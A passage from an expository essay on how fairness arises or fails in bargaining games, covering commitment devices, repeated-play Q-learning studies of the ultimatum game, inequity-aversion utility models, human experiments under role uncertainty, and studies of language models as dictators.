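Where interests conflict, something has to keep the strong agent from taking back its 1. Rawls's parties know that their agreement is final, and they may not agree to anything they couldn't honour in good faith. He calls the difficulty of keeping an agreement the *strains of commitment*, and argues that it counts against principles that sacrifice the worst-off for a higher average. He also assumes that people in a just society comply willingly because they have a sense of justice. Harsanyi doubted that this would last, because whole societies seem to reach such levels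 of public spirit only for short periods, such as during revolutions or popular wars. Binmore holds that fair agreements have to enforce themselves. An agent that maximises its own return has no sense of justice, so its designer must find another way to hold it to the agreement.

Outside enforcement is the most direct option. In the helping game, a fine of more than 1 for failing to help makes helping the best response if the enforcer notices every failure. If it notices only a quarter of them, the fine has to exceed 4. The enforcer also needs to know that the agent was in the strong role and could have helped, which may be hard in a negotiation where each side's options are private.

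A designer can also commit an agent to a policy by fixing its weights. If the designer trains a network on the joint return and then stops training, the network continues to help after it sees that it has the strong role, because nothing recalculates whether helping benefits it. Resuming training on the agent's own return would break this commitment, since it would immediately start reducing the probability of helping. The commitment can also fail without retraining if the system plans as it acts, because a program that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome for itself would find the gain of 1 from not helping.

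A third possibility is a decision rule that keeps the agent to its earlier plans. Some philosophers defend *resolute choice*, in which an agent carries out a plan because it had good reason to adopt it, even if it would now prefer to do something else. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it learned its situation. Either rule leads to helping only if the agent also treats its copy's choice as changing with its own, because the best plan against a fixed opponent was never to help. The main objection is that once the coin has landed, the strong agent knows that giving up 1 gains it nothing in this game, and the benefit it would have had in the weak role belongs to an outcome that did not happen. Defenders answer that copies following such a rule average 1 per game, while copies that reconsider after the toss average 0.

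### When early information destroys insurance

A similar problem arises in insurance, where people can insure each other against a risk only while they don't know who will suffer the loss. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considers people who own claims to corn that pay out in different states of the world. If somebody announces the true state before trading opens, people whose claims pay out in that state gain, the others lose, and they can no longer share the risk. Economists call this loss of risk-sharing the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

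The coin toss that assigns roles works like such an announcement. Suppose two agents with square-root utility will split a pie of size 1, with 0.9 going to the proposer and 0.1 to the other agent, unless they have signed a binding contract to share equally. Before the toss, each agent has an even chance of getting 0.9 or 0.1, which it values the same as a certain 0.4. The contract guarantees 0.5, so each would give up as much as 0.1 to sign it. After the toss, the proposer would lose 0.4 by signing, so it refuses. Agents whose utility equals their share would be indifferent before the toss, because they expect 0.5 either way.

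Whether the announcement does harm depends more on its timing than on its content. Hirshleifer finds that people who have already traded to the positions they want no longer have a reason to pay to prevent it. Likewise, learning the roles does no harm to agents who have already signed a binding contract.

Withholding information can also do harm. Hirshleifer adds that where people produce goods as well as trade them, public information helps them choose better investments, and this gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models the trade-off in an economy without insurance contracts. Public information helps people protect themselves by reacting to shocks but weakens the insurance they get through markets. When market insurance works better than self-protection, even free and accurate public information is undesirable.

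Hiding information from a team with common payoffs can only lower the payoff it can achieve. If the two robots couldn't see their own needs, their best shared plan would be to always be cautious, which averages 5. Seeing its own need lets each robot act on it, which raises the average to 5.04. If both robots could see both needs, the one with the higher need could always take the resource, and the average would be 5.5.

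### Seeing the role and exploiting it

The helping game separates the effect of seeing the role from the effect of the objective. In a version that hides the role, both players have a button marked "help" that works only for the player in the strong role, and neither knows who that is. Half the time, pressing it lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and whether the agent receives 3 still depends only on its copy. The formula for *u*(*x*, *y*) and both slopes are therefore unchanged.

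| What training maximises | Role visible | Role hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own return, with the copy held fixed | never helps, average 0 | never helps, average 0 |
| Joint return of both copies | always helps, average 1 | always helps, average 1 |

In the helping game, changing the objective affects the outcome, but hiding the role does not. The unhelpful policy is the same for both players, so role-blind copies can still follow it. Hiding the role mattered in the demand game because a role-blind policy couldn't carry out the unequal convention.

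A policy trained on the joint return does at least as well when it can see its role, because it could ignore the information. Suppose the weak role can also help, but must give up 1 to give the strong role 0.5. A role-blind policy that always helps averages 0.75 per copy, because half of what the weak role gives up is lost. A role-conditioned policy that helps only when it is strong averages 1.

The unfairness therefore comes from optimising an agent's own return once its role is known, whether in training or while the agent is acting, and not from observing the role. An ultimatum-game policy that maximises the joint return under square-root utility can observe that it is the proposer and still offer half. Its acceptance threshold as responder can be anything up to half, because its copies never offer less. If the threshold is 1 out of 10, the policy splits every pie equally with its copies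 but accepts 1 from any outsider who offers it.

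## Repeated play, reputation and noise between agents that know their roles

The argument that fairness requires role-blindness, parameter sharing or early commitment assumes that the players meet only once. In repeated play, even an agent that cares only about its own return may get a better offer later by refusing a low one now.

### Two learners that remember the last round

In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two learners played the ultimatum game with each other for about 100 million rounds. Offers and acceptance thresholds could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie. Each learner was rewarded only for its own payoff, knew its role, and kept separate tables of estimates for proposing and responding.

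The learners used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Here the situation is the offer and the threshold from the previous round, which gives nine situations with three actions each. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and one time in a hundred it picks at random. After each round it updates the estimate it has just used:

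Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + δ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

The reward is *r*, the new situation is *s*′, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future rewards count. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the new result, and a reward one round later is worth nine-tenths as much as the same reward now.

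With those two values, most pairs learned to offer half and demand half. The rest settled on offering and accepting 0.3.

The learners reached this outcome in two phases. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they abandoned choices that made deals fail or wasted money. Responders who demanded 0.8 rarely got a deal, and once they stopped demanding it, proposers had no reason to offer it. Three combinations then remained: a half offered and a half demanded, 0.3 offered and 0.3 accepted, and a half offered to a responder who would have accepted 0.3. The last disappeared because the proposer learned that it could offer 0.3.

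When a responder was receiving 0.3, it sometimes raised its threshold to 0.5 because it estimated a higher value for rounds with equal splits. The next deal then failed. After that, either the proposer raised its offer and both players received 0.5 from then on, or the responder lowered its threshold back to 0.3.

Pairs rarely changed their behavior later. A proposer that has kept 0.7 for a long time values a low offer at 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. A single refusal lowers this estimate to about 6.75, still well above the 5 that endless equal splits are worth.

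When Zheng and his co-authors lowered the discount factor δ to 0.1 and kept the learning rate the same, equal splits disappeared and the players settled on 0.3. With a high learning rate of α = 0.9, the learners forgot so quickly that no outcome was reliably stable, even with δ at 0.9.

### What a refusal is worth

Whether a responder gains by refusing a low offer depends on the discount factor, δ. Suppose that one refusal permanently raises the proposer's offer from 0.3 to 0.5. The responder loses 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in every later round, so refusing pays if 0.2δ/(1 − δ) is more than 0.3, or δ is above 0.6. At a δ of 0.9, refusing would pay even if it took up to four refusals in a row to raise the offer, while at 0.1 even a single refusal would not pay.

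This calculation is crude, but it fits the simulations surprisingly well. Zheng and colleagues found the two outcomes about equally common with a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.6. The break-even discount factor is the low offer divided by 0.5, so a low offer of 0.45 gives 0.9. The outcomes were again about equally common in simulations with that low offer and δ = 0.9. With a low offer of 0.1, nearly all the learners shared equally.

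The results were much the same whether the players took turns proposing, drew their roles at random or kept the same role throughout. Fixed roles are the most informative case because a permanent proposer never has to respond, so concern about its own time in the weak role can't explain why it offers half. It offers half because the responder has learned to refuse anything less. Repetition therefore produces the even split without random role assignment.

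Random roles should even make refusing slightly less attractive. If the responder will be the proposer in half of the later rounds, only the other half repay its refusal, and the break-even point rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The simulations with δ = 0.9 were above both figures. (The stability calculation in *Decoding fairness* leaves this difference out, because it values each role as if the agent would keep it forever.)

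### Later work on repeated bargaining

Members of the same group later found that fair play can depend on what the proposer remembers. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies learners with an added reward for fairness, but uses learners rewarded only by payoff as its baseline. With fixed roles, the paper reports fair play about 85 per cent of the time in that baseline. When the proposer saw only its own last offer, rather than the last offer and the last threshold, both players settled on the low split if there was little or no reward for fairness.

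The proposer in the original set-up has unusually good information because it sees the threshold the responder has just used, even when the deal went through. A proposer that remembers only its own offer has the same memory after a refusal as after a deal, so it can't respond to a refusal by changing its next offer. It can still learn slowly from the lost payoff, but in these simulations that was not enough.

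Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* that longer games can make bargaining less fair. They model separate populations of proposers and responders who choose between half and a low amount. Each player either always makes the same choice or reacts to its partner's last move. After each round, the game continues with probability δ.

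One fair pair consists of two "compliers", who both start with a half and then copy the partner's last move. A proposer that always offers low gets nothing from such a responder in the first round, but the responder then lowers its demand, and the proposer keeps nearly everything from the second round on. With a low offer of 0.05, the proposer averages 0.95δ per round, compared with 0.5 from sharing, so always offering low earns more once δ is above about 0.53. In simulations with 50 players in each role, equal splits were more common at δ = 0.3 than at 0.9.

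A responder that always demands half, paired with a proposer that complies, can resist a pair that always plays low, however long the game lasts. But in Mandal and colleagues' study, no fair pair could resist every unfair pair tested, and a population in which everybody plays low was also always stable. A long game therefore helps whichever side is prepared to hold out. In Zheng's simulations, that was usually, but not always, the responder.

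*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes a second Q-learning study, in which players on a grid could raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds. This study also found more fairness when learners valued past experience and future rewards. The review cautions that other learning models might produce the same patterns. These small tables also differ from the networks that developers train. With only three possible offers, a proposer can't test a responder by cutting its offer from 0.5 to 0.49, and small cuts like this gradually moved several of the one-shot models away from the fair split.

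### When the prospect of the weak role sustains sharing

In those experiments the responder's refusals hold the proposer to an equal split. A proposer might also share because it expects to be the responder later and doesn't want its partner to keep nine-tenths. Random role assignment would then contribute to fairness, under conditions that can be calculated.

Suppose two agents divide a pie of 1 in every game, and a fair coin decides who proposes each time. Their utility is the square root of their share. They split equally until one of them keeps 0.9, and from then on every game ends 9 to 1 in favour of whoever proposes. Today's proposer does best to share if

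√0.5 ≥ (1 − δ) √0.9 + δ · ½(√0.9 + √0.1)

The left side is 0.707, the utility per game from sharing. The right side combines 0.949 from the larger share in the current game with an average of 0.632 in later games. The condition holds if δ is at least about 0.76. If δ is the chance of another game, the pair must expect to play a little over four games in all.

The threat depends on the roles changing, because a permanent proposer would welcome 9-to-1 splits. It also depends on the curved utility function. If utility equals the share itself, both regimes average one half. A proposer that keeps 0.9 then gains 0.4 today and loses nothing later, so the threat fails at every discount factor below 1.

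Agents with linear utility therefore need a different punishment, such as rejection. In the harshest version, after an unfair split, proposers offer nothing from then on and responders refuse anything less than the whole pie. Neither side gains by deviating alone, since a responder gets nothing by accepting zero and a proposer would have to give up the whole pie to get a deal. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which each threat sustains equal splits.

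| Punishment for keeping 0.9 | Utility equals share | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Every later game ends 9 to 1 | none is high enough | 0.76 |
| No deals in any later game | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Ending all deals is a stronger threat, but it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. If the agents can renegotiate, both will want to start dealing again, so the threat does less to deter a proposer that expects this.

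Economists study the same problem as risk-sharing without commitment. Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion's *Reciprocity without commitment* (1993) models households with uncertain incomes that help each other although nobody can enforce the arrangement. The arrangement lasts only if a household with a good harvest prefers helping now to losing its partner's help in future. If the lucky household would be unwilling to share fully, the two may still manage smaller transfers.

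The role game works the same way. With square-root utility and the threat of 9-to-1 splits, a discount factor of 0.7 can support a split of about 62 to 38, and 0.6 can support 78 to 22. At 0.5 or below, the agents can't improve on 9 to 1. These figures assume the same split in every game. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) allows shares to depend on history, so someone who is tempted to leave can receive more both now and later. A lucky draw can then give one agent a lasting advantage.

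Binmore's *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* (2001) traces human food sharing to this kind of mutual insurance. He compares early foragers to vampire bats, which starve after about 60 hours without blood and are more likely to feed a roost-mate that has fed them before. Each bat has to police its own partner. He thinks early human bands were similar, because anyone facing punishment by the group could leave. In modern foraging bands, by contrast, the whole group mocks or shuns people who don't share.

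Ordinary self-play usually doesn't provide the conditions for this insurance. If an agent's return covers a single game, δ is effectively zero across games, however many games the training run contains. To make the insurance possible, the designer would have to put many games with the same partner into one training episode, redraw the roles between games, and let the agents remember how their partner behaved.

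### Proposers who know what a responder has accepted

Reputation can take the place of repeated meetings if players learn how others have behaved. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a game that has only two possible offers, high and low, both less than half of the total. "Reasonable" players offer low and accept low, while "fair" players offer high and demand high. A third type, which could be called lenient, offers high but accepts low. Strategies that earn more become more common.

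Without information about past games, the reasonable players take over. Lenient players earn as much as fair ones while everyone makes high offers, so the threat of refusal weakens, as it does in one-shot self-play.

Now suppose that players who normally offer high reduce their offers by an average of *a* to responders who accept low offers. Lenient players then earn less than fair ones, even when nobody else offers low. In a population of only fair and reasonable players, the reasonable ones win only if they start as more than a fraction 1 − *h* + *a* of the population, where *h* is the high offer. With *h* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.1, this threshold is 70 per cent.

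Nowak and his co-authors also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold, subject to one restriction. In each generation, a player took each role about 50 times. A fraction *w* of the population learned of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, they offered slightly less to see whether the responder would take it. With *w* = 0, offers and thresholds fell close to zero. As *w* rose, both approached one half, with thresholds slightly below offers.

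This result depends heavily on the restriction that a player's offer and threshold could not add up to more than 1. Nowak and colleagues explain in a note that if the restriction is lifted and proposers know thresholds perfectly, the responder in effect makes the offer, and proposers end up giving away almost the whole pie. Information therefore moves the advantage from proposers to responders, and the restriction stops this shift halfway. The restriction also partly ties the two roles together, since a player that demands more than half as responder has to offer less than half as proposer. So the simulations are good evidence that reputation can protect responders, but weaker evidence that reputation by itself leads to an equal split.

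### Noisy selection in one-shot games

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) removed repetition and reputation in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In their simulations, each of 100 players plays every other player in both roles. One player then copies another's strategy. The chance of being copied is proportional to e^(*w*π), where π is a player's average payoff and *w* (unrelated to the *w* above) is the strength of selection. When *w* is small, luck has more influence than success on which strategies spread. With probability *u*, the player adopts a random strategy instead of copying.

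Over a range of settings, average offers were between 30 and 50 per cent of the pie and average demands between 25 and 40 per cent, close to what people offer and demand in laboratory experiments. Under strong selection, offers were low again. In one set of runs that allowed only multiples of one-twelfth, the most common strategy under strong selection was to offer and demand one-twelfth of the pie.

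Two effects produce the higher numbers. When random strategies are rare, the population contains at most two strategies at a time, and one succeeds by earning more than the other. As with Page and Nowak's tied players, a player who offers and demands 0.3 earns more than one who offers and demands 0.2. A player with a higher number beats more rivals but by a smaller margin, and when selection is very weak, the best compromise is one third.

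When random strategies are common, a player meets responders with every possible threshold, so it does best to offer half, which many of them accept, and to demand nothing. For cases in between, Rand and colleagues derive the most common strategy under very weak selection. With *N* players and *Nu* greater than 1, this strategy offers (1 + *Nu*)/(4 + 2*Nu*) and demands 1/(2 + *Nu*). If *Nu* is 2, for example, it offers 0.375 and demands 0.25.

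The same pattern appears when proposers and responders form two separate populations and never change roles, so random role assignment is not responsible for it either.

Akdeniz and van Veelen's warning about averages applies here too, but Rand and his co-authors partly answer it. When selection is weak enough, the most common strategy, not just the average one, makes substantial offers and demands, and the researchers report similar results when newcomers differ only slightly from their parents. They also questioned 140 people who played the game online for 40 cents. Those who found it harder to tell who around them was successful offered and demanded more, as the model predicts. But this is a correlation in one small survey, so it doesn't establish that such surroundings made them fairer.

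Even if the model explains human generosity, developers can't expect the same mechanism to produce much generosity in their agents, because a better optimiser corresponds to stronger selection, which lowers offers.

### Choosing among outcomes that enforce themselves

Repetition allows an equal split but does not guarantee one. By the *folk theorem* of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that both prefer to no agreement. In repeated bargaining over a pie, these outcomes include an equal split and a 9-to-1 split, so something other than repetition has to determine which outcome the players reach.

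In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that people use the veil of ignorance to choose only among self-enforcing arrangements, which everybody will still have a reason to keep once they know who they are. He criticises both Harsanyi and Rawls for assuming that people are committed to the hypothetical agreement.

Without outside enforcement, Binmore argues, this procedure leads to an egalitarian result. If *x* is what each person gets under the agreement, *s* is what each would get without one, and *w* is a weight that society gives each person, the agreement for Adam and Eve satisfies

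(*x*ₐ − *s*ₐ)/*w*ₐ = (*x*ₑ − *s*ₑ)/*w*ₑ

With equal weights, both gain the same amount. With outside enforcement, he thinks Harsanyi's rule of maximising total welfare would apply instead.

The weights don't guarantee equal splits. Binmore expects them to shift over time until the fair outcome matches the one Adam and Eve would reach by bargaining face to face with whatever power they have. Two copies that regularly swap roles might keep equal weights, but an agent that is always in the weak role has no assurance of keeping them.

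Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, accepts much of this framework but poses a dilemma for it. Binmore assumes that people cheat whenever it benefits them, so cooperation requires them to watch each other closely. If they did, they could have settled on an arrangement by ordinary bargaining, and a sense of justice would have given nobody an advantage. If they did not, determined cheats would often have gone unseen, and many of the arrangements Binmore has in mind would have collapsed. For example, a forager who found honey while alone could eat some and hide the rest.

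Seabright considers the possibility that people watched each other enough to enforce rules but not enough to bargain over them. He finds this unlikely because punishing others is a burden, so somebody must also watch the punishers, whereas a group could agree on its rules by meeting only occasionally.

The first half of the dilemma, about why a sense of justice would have evolved, need not concern a designer who selects an equilibrium for a group of agents. The second half matters more, because refusals and reputations can only discipline behaviour that somebody observes. In Zhang's simulations, hiding the responder's last threshold from the proposer was enough to make them fail.

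Seabright concludes that people must have evolved preferences that are not purely selfish, especially a tendency to repay kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off. He argues that a few such people can be enough to change how everyone else behaves, because selfish people then gain by building a reputation for trustworthiness.

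## Agents that share although they know their role

The whole argument assumes that a player's return counts only its own payoff. The people Seabright describes don't fit this assumption, because they repay kindness and punish cheating even when this lowers their own payoff. An agent whose reward includes fairness still learns a best response in each role, but that best response can be an equal split.

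### How much dislike of inequality is enough

The standard way to put fairness into a payoff comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. A player who receives *x* while the other receives *y* has the utility

U = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. (This α is not the learning rate in Q-learning.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They call such preferences *inequity aversion*.

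The *dictator game* shows the effect of β by itself. One player, the dictator, divides a pie of 1, and the other has no say. A dictator who gives away *s* keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so its utility is (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*). Each extra unit it gives lowers its own payoff by 1 but shrinks its lead by 2, which adds 2β to its utility. It therefore gives nothing if β is below ½ and half if β is above ½, even though it knows its role, faces no threat and will never meet the other player again.

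In the ultimatum game, the responder's α matters too. Accepting a share *s* below one half is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), and refusing is worth 0, so the responder accepts only if *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α). If α = 1, this minimum is one third, and a selfish proposer who knows the responder's α offers exactly one third.

A selfish proposer may offer a third even without knowing whom it faces. Fehr and Schmidt assume a population with four levels of α. The last two columns of the table below follow from their numbers.

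| α | Share of population | Smallest share accepted | Chance that a random responder accepts this offer | Selfish proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

These proportions were chosen to fit ultimatum experiments, so only their fit to other games tests the theory. The same proportions roughly fit those games too.

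The responder's threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so a responder's dislike of being behind cannot produce an equal split on its own if the proposer can choose any offer. It does make the threat to refuse low offers last. In ordinary self-play, responders learn to accept stray low offers because 1 out of 10 is better than nothing. A responder with α = 1 learns to refuse them, because accepting 1 while the proposer keeps 9 is worth 1 − 8 = −7 to it. If it starts by insisting on 5, it will still learn to accept 4, which is worth 2 to it, but its threshold will not fall below 3⅓.

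Most people seem to fall below the dictator's threshold. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. Someone with these values would reject any offer below about 24 per cent of the pie as responder and keep everything as dictator.

Real dictators are less extreme than that. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 20 per cent gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half and the other 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that their formula can't explain the middle group and suggest a curved penalty for being ahead. A designer who uses the straight-line version in a reward should expect behaviour to flip between β = 0.49 and β = 0.51.

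Competition can cancel the effect of these preferences. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if several proposers bid for one responder, who can take only the highest offer, at least two of them offer the whole sum, whatever anyone's α and β. Experiments with nine proposers, run in four countries, reached this outcome after five or six rounds. A proposer who declines to outbid the others doesn't prevent inequality and ends up with less than the responder. When responders compete instead, the proposer can keep everything if even one responder has α = 0, unless the proposer strongly dislikes being ahead. So an agent with a fairness term in its reward might share in a two-sided negotiation and still take part in very unequal deals in a market.

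### A fairness goal for the responder alone

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave Q-learners a second goal besides money. Each player keeps two tables of estimates, one for future payoffs (Q_P) and one for future fairness rewards (Q_F). It earns a fairness reward *r* in every round in which both players receive the same amount, and none otherwise. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

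(1 − ω) Q_P + ω Q_F

where the weight ω runs from 0 (only money) to 1 (only fairness). The rest of the set-up follows Zheng and colleagues' simulations with fixed roles, including the three possible offers and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the results average 100 runs of 100 million rounds.

When both players had the fairness goal, the share of proposers offering half rose from about 85 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as *r* and ω increased. Responders behaved less predictably. With *r* = 0.2 and ω = 0.2, most insisted on half, and some pairs settled on 0.3. At ω = 0.5, proposers always offered half, but most responders would have accepted 0.3. At ω = 0.8, most responders again insisted on half. As ω approached 1, all three thresholds, even 0.8, became about equally common, because a failed deal leaves both players with nothing and so counts as fair.

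A single-round calculation explains most of this. Accepting an offer of 0.3 gives the responder 0.3(1 − ω), while refusing it gives the fairness reward, ω*r*. With *r* = 0.2, refusing is better only if ω is above 0.6. Below that, a responder who nearly always receives half has no reason to refuse an occasional offer of 0.3, so its threat to refuse fades, as it does in one-shot self-play.

This time the proposer doesn't exploit the weaker threat. If the responder would accept 0.3, offering 0.3 is worth 0.7(1 − ω) to the proposer, and offering half is worth 0.5(1 − ω) + ω*r*. With *r* = 0.2, the two are equal at ω = 0.5. Above that weight, the proposer shares without a threat. At exactly 0.5, even a small risk that the responder will refuse 0.3 makes offering half the better choice.

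Zhang and colleagues then gave the fairness goal to the responder alone. The proposer's only goal was money, and it remembered only its own last offer. That memory limit alone had been enough to eliminate fair play. When *r* and ω were both low, nearly every pair settled on offering and accepting 0.3. As they rose, nearly every pair came to offer and demand half. Hardly any agents offered or demanded 0.8 at any setting.

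The boundary between the two outcomes depends on both *r* and ω. In the single-round calculation, a responder starts to prefer refusing an offer of 0.3 when ω is 0.75 if *r* is 0.1, 0.5 if *r* is 0.3, and 0.375 if *r* is 0.5. The calculation ignores how a refusal affects later offers, so these values only roughly indicate where the boundary lies in the simulations.

The responder's reward leads it to refuse unequal deals, so an offer of 0.3 earns the proposer nothing. The proposer offers half only for this reason, as the argument predicts.

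Two features of the model make an exact equal split easier to reach. First, the model allows no offer between 0.3 and 0.5, so a proposer can't look for the lowest share that the responder will accept. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with α slightly above 0.75 rejects 0.3 and so gets half in this model, but a proposer free to choose any offer would give it only a little over 0.3. Second, the fairness reward is all or nothing, so an offer of 0.49 would earn no more of it than an offer of 0.3. A responder that values this reward enough would reject 0.49, while a responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would do so only if its α were above 24.

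### People who choose before learning their role

Experiments with people can test whether uncertainty about roles makes players more generous, but two similar designs correspond to different objectives. In one, a participant's choice determines what they receive in either role, as when one policy controls both copies. In the other, the choice applies only if they become the dictator, as in ordinary self-play.

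Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, used the first design. Dictators had 12 units, and each unit they gave away was worth only half a unit to the receiver, so an equal outcome meant giving up 8 units to leave 4 for each. Some participants knew that they were the dictator. Others chose behind a veil: they decided how much the dictator would give, a random draw then made them dictator or receiver, and their own choice fixed their payoff in that role. A third version kept the same lottery but had no second person, so the choice affected only the participant. The working paper, Hörisch (2008), reports these average transfers for 167 students at Mannheim, each of whom took part in two of the three versions:

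| | Role known | Behind the veil | Same lottery, nobody else affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 1.61 | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Women | 2.37 | 5.00 | 3.69 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.81 | 2.72 |

Transfers more than doubled behind the veil. But participants moved almost as much between their own two possible positions when nobody else was involved, so most of the increase could be insurance against a bad draw. A selfish person with square-root utility would transfer 4 units in both versions with a lottery, leaving 8 in the better position and 2 in the worse one. A selfish person who didn't mind risk would transfer nothing, because each unit transferred lowers the average payoff by a quarter of a unit.

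The women transferred significantly more when a second person was affected, which suggests that they also cared about equality for its own sake. The difference was negligible for the men. Only 14 per cent of all participants chose full equality behind the veil, so the experiment gives little support to Rawls's prediction that people would put the worst-off position first. The comparison with known roles is also based on only 36 dictators.

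The second design is closer to self-play. Every participant decides what they would do as dictator, and a draw then determines whose decision counts. Participants who become receivers get whatever somebody else chose to give, so their own generosity never benefits them. A selfish participant should therefore act as if they already knew they were the dictator.

Most people in one experiment did not share when they knew their role. In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games* (working paper 2008, journal article 2011), Iriberri and Rey-Biel offered a choice between a selfish action, a costly action that increased the total payoff and a costly action that reduced it. Increasing the total was the most common choice when roles were uncertain, at 64 per cent, but the selfish action was the most common when roles were known, at 69 per cent. The share of choices that reduced the total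 rose from 1 per cent to 11 per cent when roles were known.

Increasing the total payoff was still the most common choice in an additional treatment with a comprehension test, where 93 per cent of participants understood the payoffs. This suggests that the result wasn't mainly due to participants mistakenly thinking that their choice would also set their payoff as receiver. Iriberri and Rey-Biel warn against measuring social preferences with uncertain roles, because doing so led them to classify 74 per cent of participants as people who maximise total welfare, compared with 21 per cent when roles were known.

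In a later study, *Standard vs random dictator games* (Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano, 2021), 88 students in Seville divided 10 euros at eleven different probabilities that their decision would count. They gave less as that probability rose. The wording also affected how much they gave. Students who saw the probability that their choice would count gave 3.69 euros on average, while those who saw the probability that it would not count gave 4.89.

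One explanation is that people enjoy being generous when they probably won't have to give anything up. Another is that they reason as though their partner will choose as they do, like Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*. This would also make them give more when they are likely to be the receiver. The design can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, an agent that learns only from its own return would not respond to the odds this way.

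Asking people to think about the veil doesn't determine what they will consider fair, either. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants stated their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. Their choices became less selfish but also more polarised, because some favoured equality and others a larger total.

### Language models as dictators

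Language models usually split the money evenly when a prompt makes them the dictator. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by telling each that it had 10 dollars to distribute between itself and another participant. The prompt had ten neutral wordings, each repeated ten times. Most models typically gave half, whereas people give about 28 per cent on average. Uneven splits more often favoured the other participant, although Qwen 2.5 was more inclined to keep the larger share.

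The researchers also varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long prompts DeepSeek and xAI use in their own products pushed several models, including Gemini and GPT, towards giving away more than half, while Anthropic's prompt for Claude had little effect on any of them. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split almost regardless of the prompt. Gemini's choices varied much more, and it gave more when the currency was called "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

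None of those prompts told a model what kind of player to be. Whoever deploys a model in the strong role can do that with one word, and undo much of its generosity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4 per cent under a neutral prompt, 49.1 per cent when described as generous and 22.1 per cent when described as selfish. Mood can affect giving too. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced sadness made reasoning models give more, while models without a reasoning mode responded less consistently.

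The Llama study also identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish prompts, and combined them into a single direction. The team then shifted the model's activity along this direction while it answered a neutral prompt. Shifting it one way moved the model's giving towards half, and shifting it the other way moved the giving towards zero. The same intervention had no noticeable effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

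In the ultimatum game, that push raised both the model's offers as proposer and the smallest offer it would accept as responder. Since one internal change affected both roles, this is some evidence for the kind of link between them that could make shared parameters matter. But the researchers imposed the change from outside. Training the model on its own return need not produce the same change, and can adjust the two roles separately if that increases the return.

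Without such steering, models can make high offers and also accept low ones. According to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT and Qwen gave more than people did as dictators but were willing to accept less than people as responders. Self-play that trains each agent on its own return would immediately give proposers a reason to offer less, since the slide to 9 to 1 in the ultimatum game began from a population that behaved this way.

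These results don't refute the argument about random roles, because the models don't meet its conditions. The models were trained first to predict human text and then on people's judgements of their answers, and training did not reward them for gaining the dollars in the prompt. Human text and judgements favour sharing. When people rated possible divisions for *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), they rated dictators highest for splitting equally and lower for giving either less or more. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the even splits may come from training biases, a lack of self-interest or a reliance on fairness as the safe answer, but note that these explanations are hard to tell apart.

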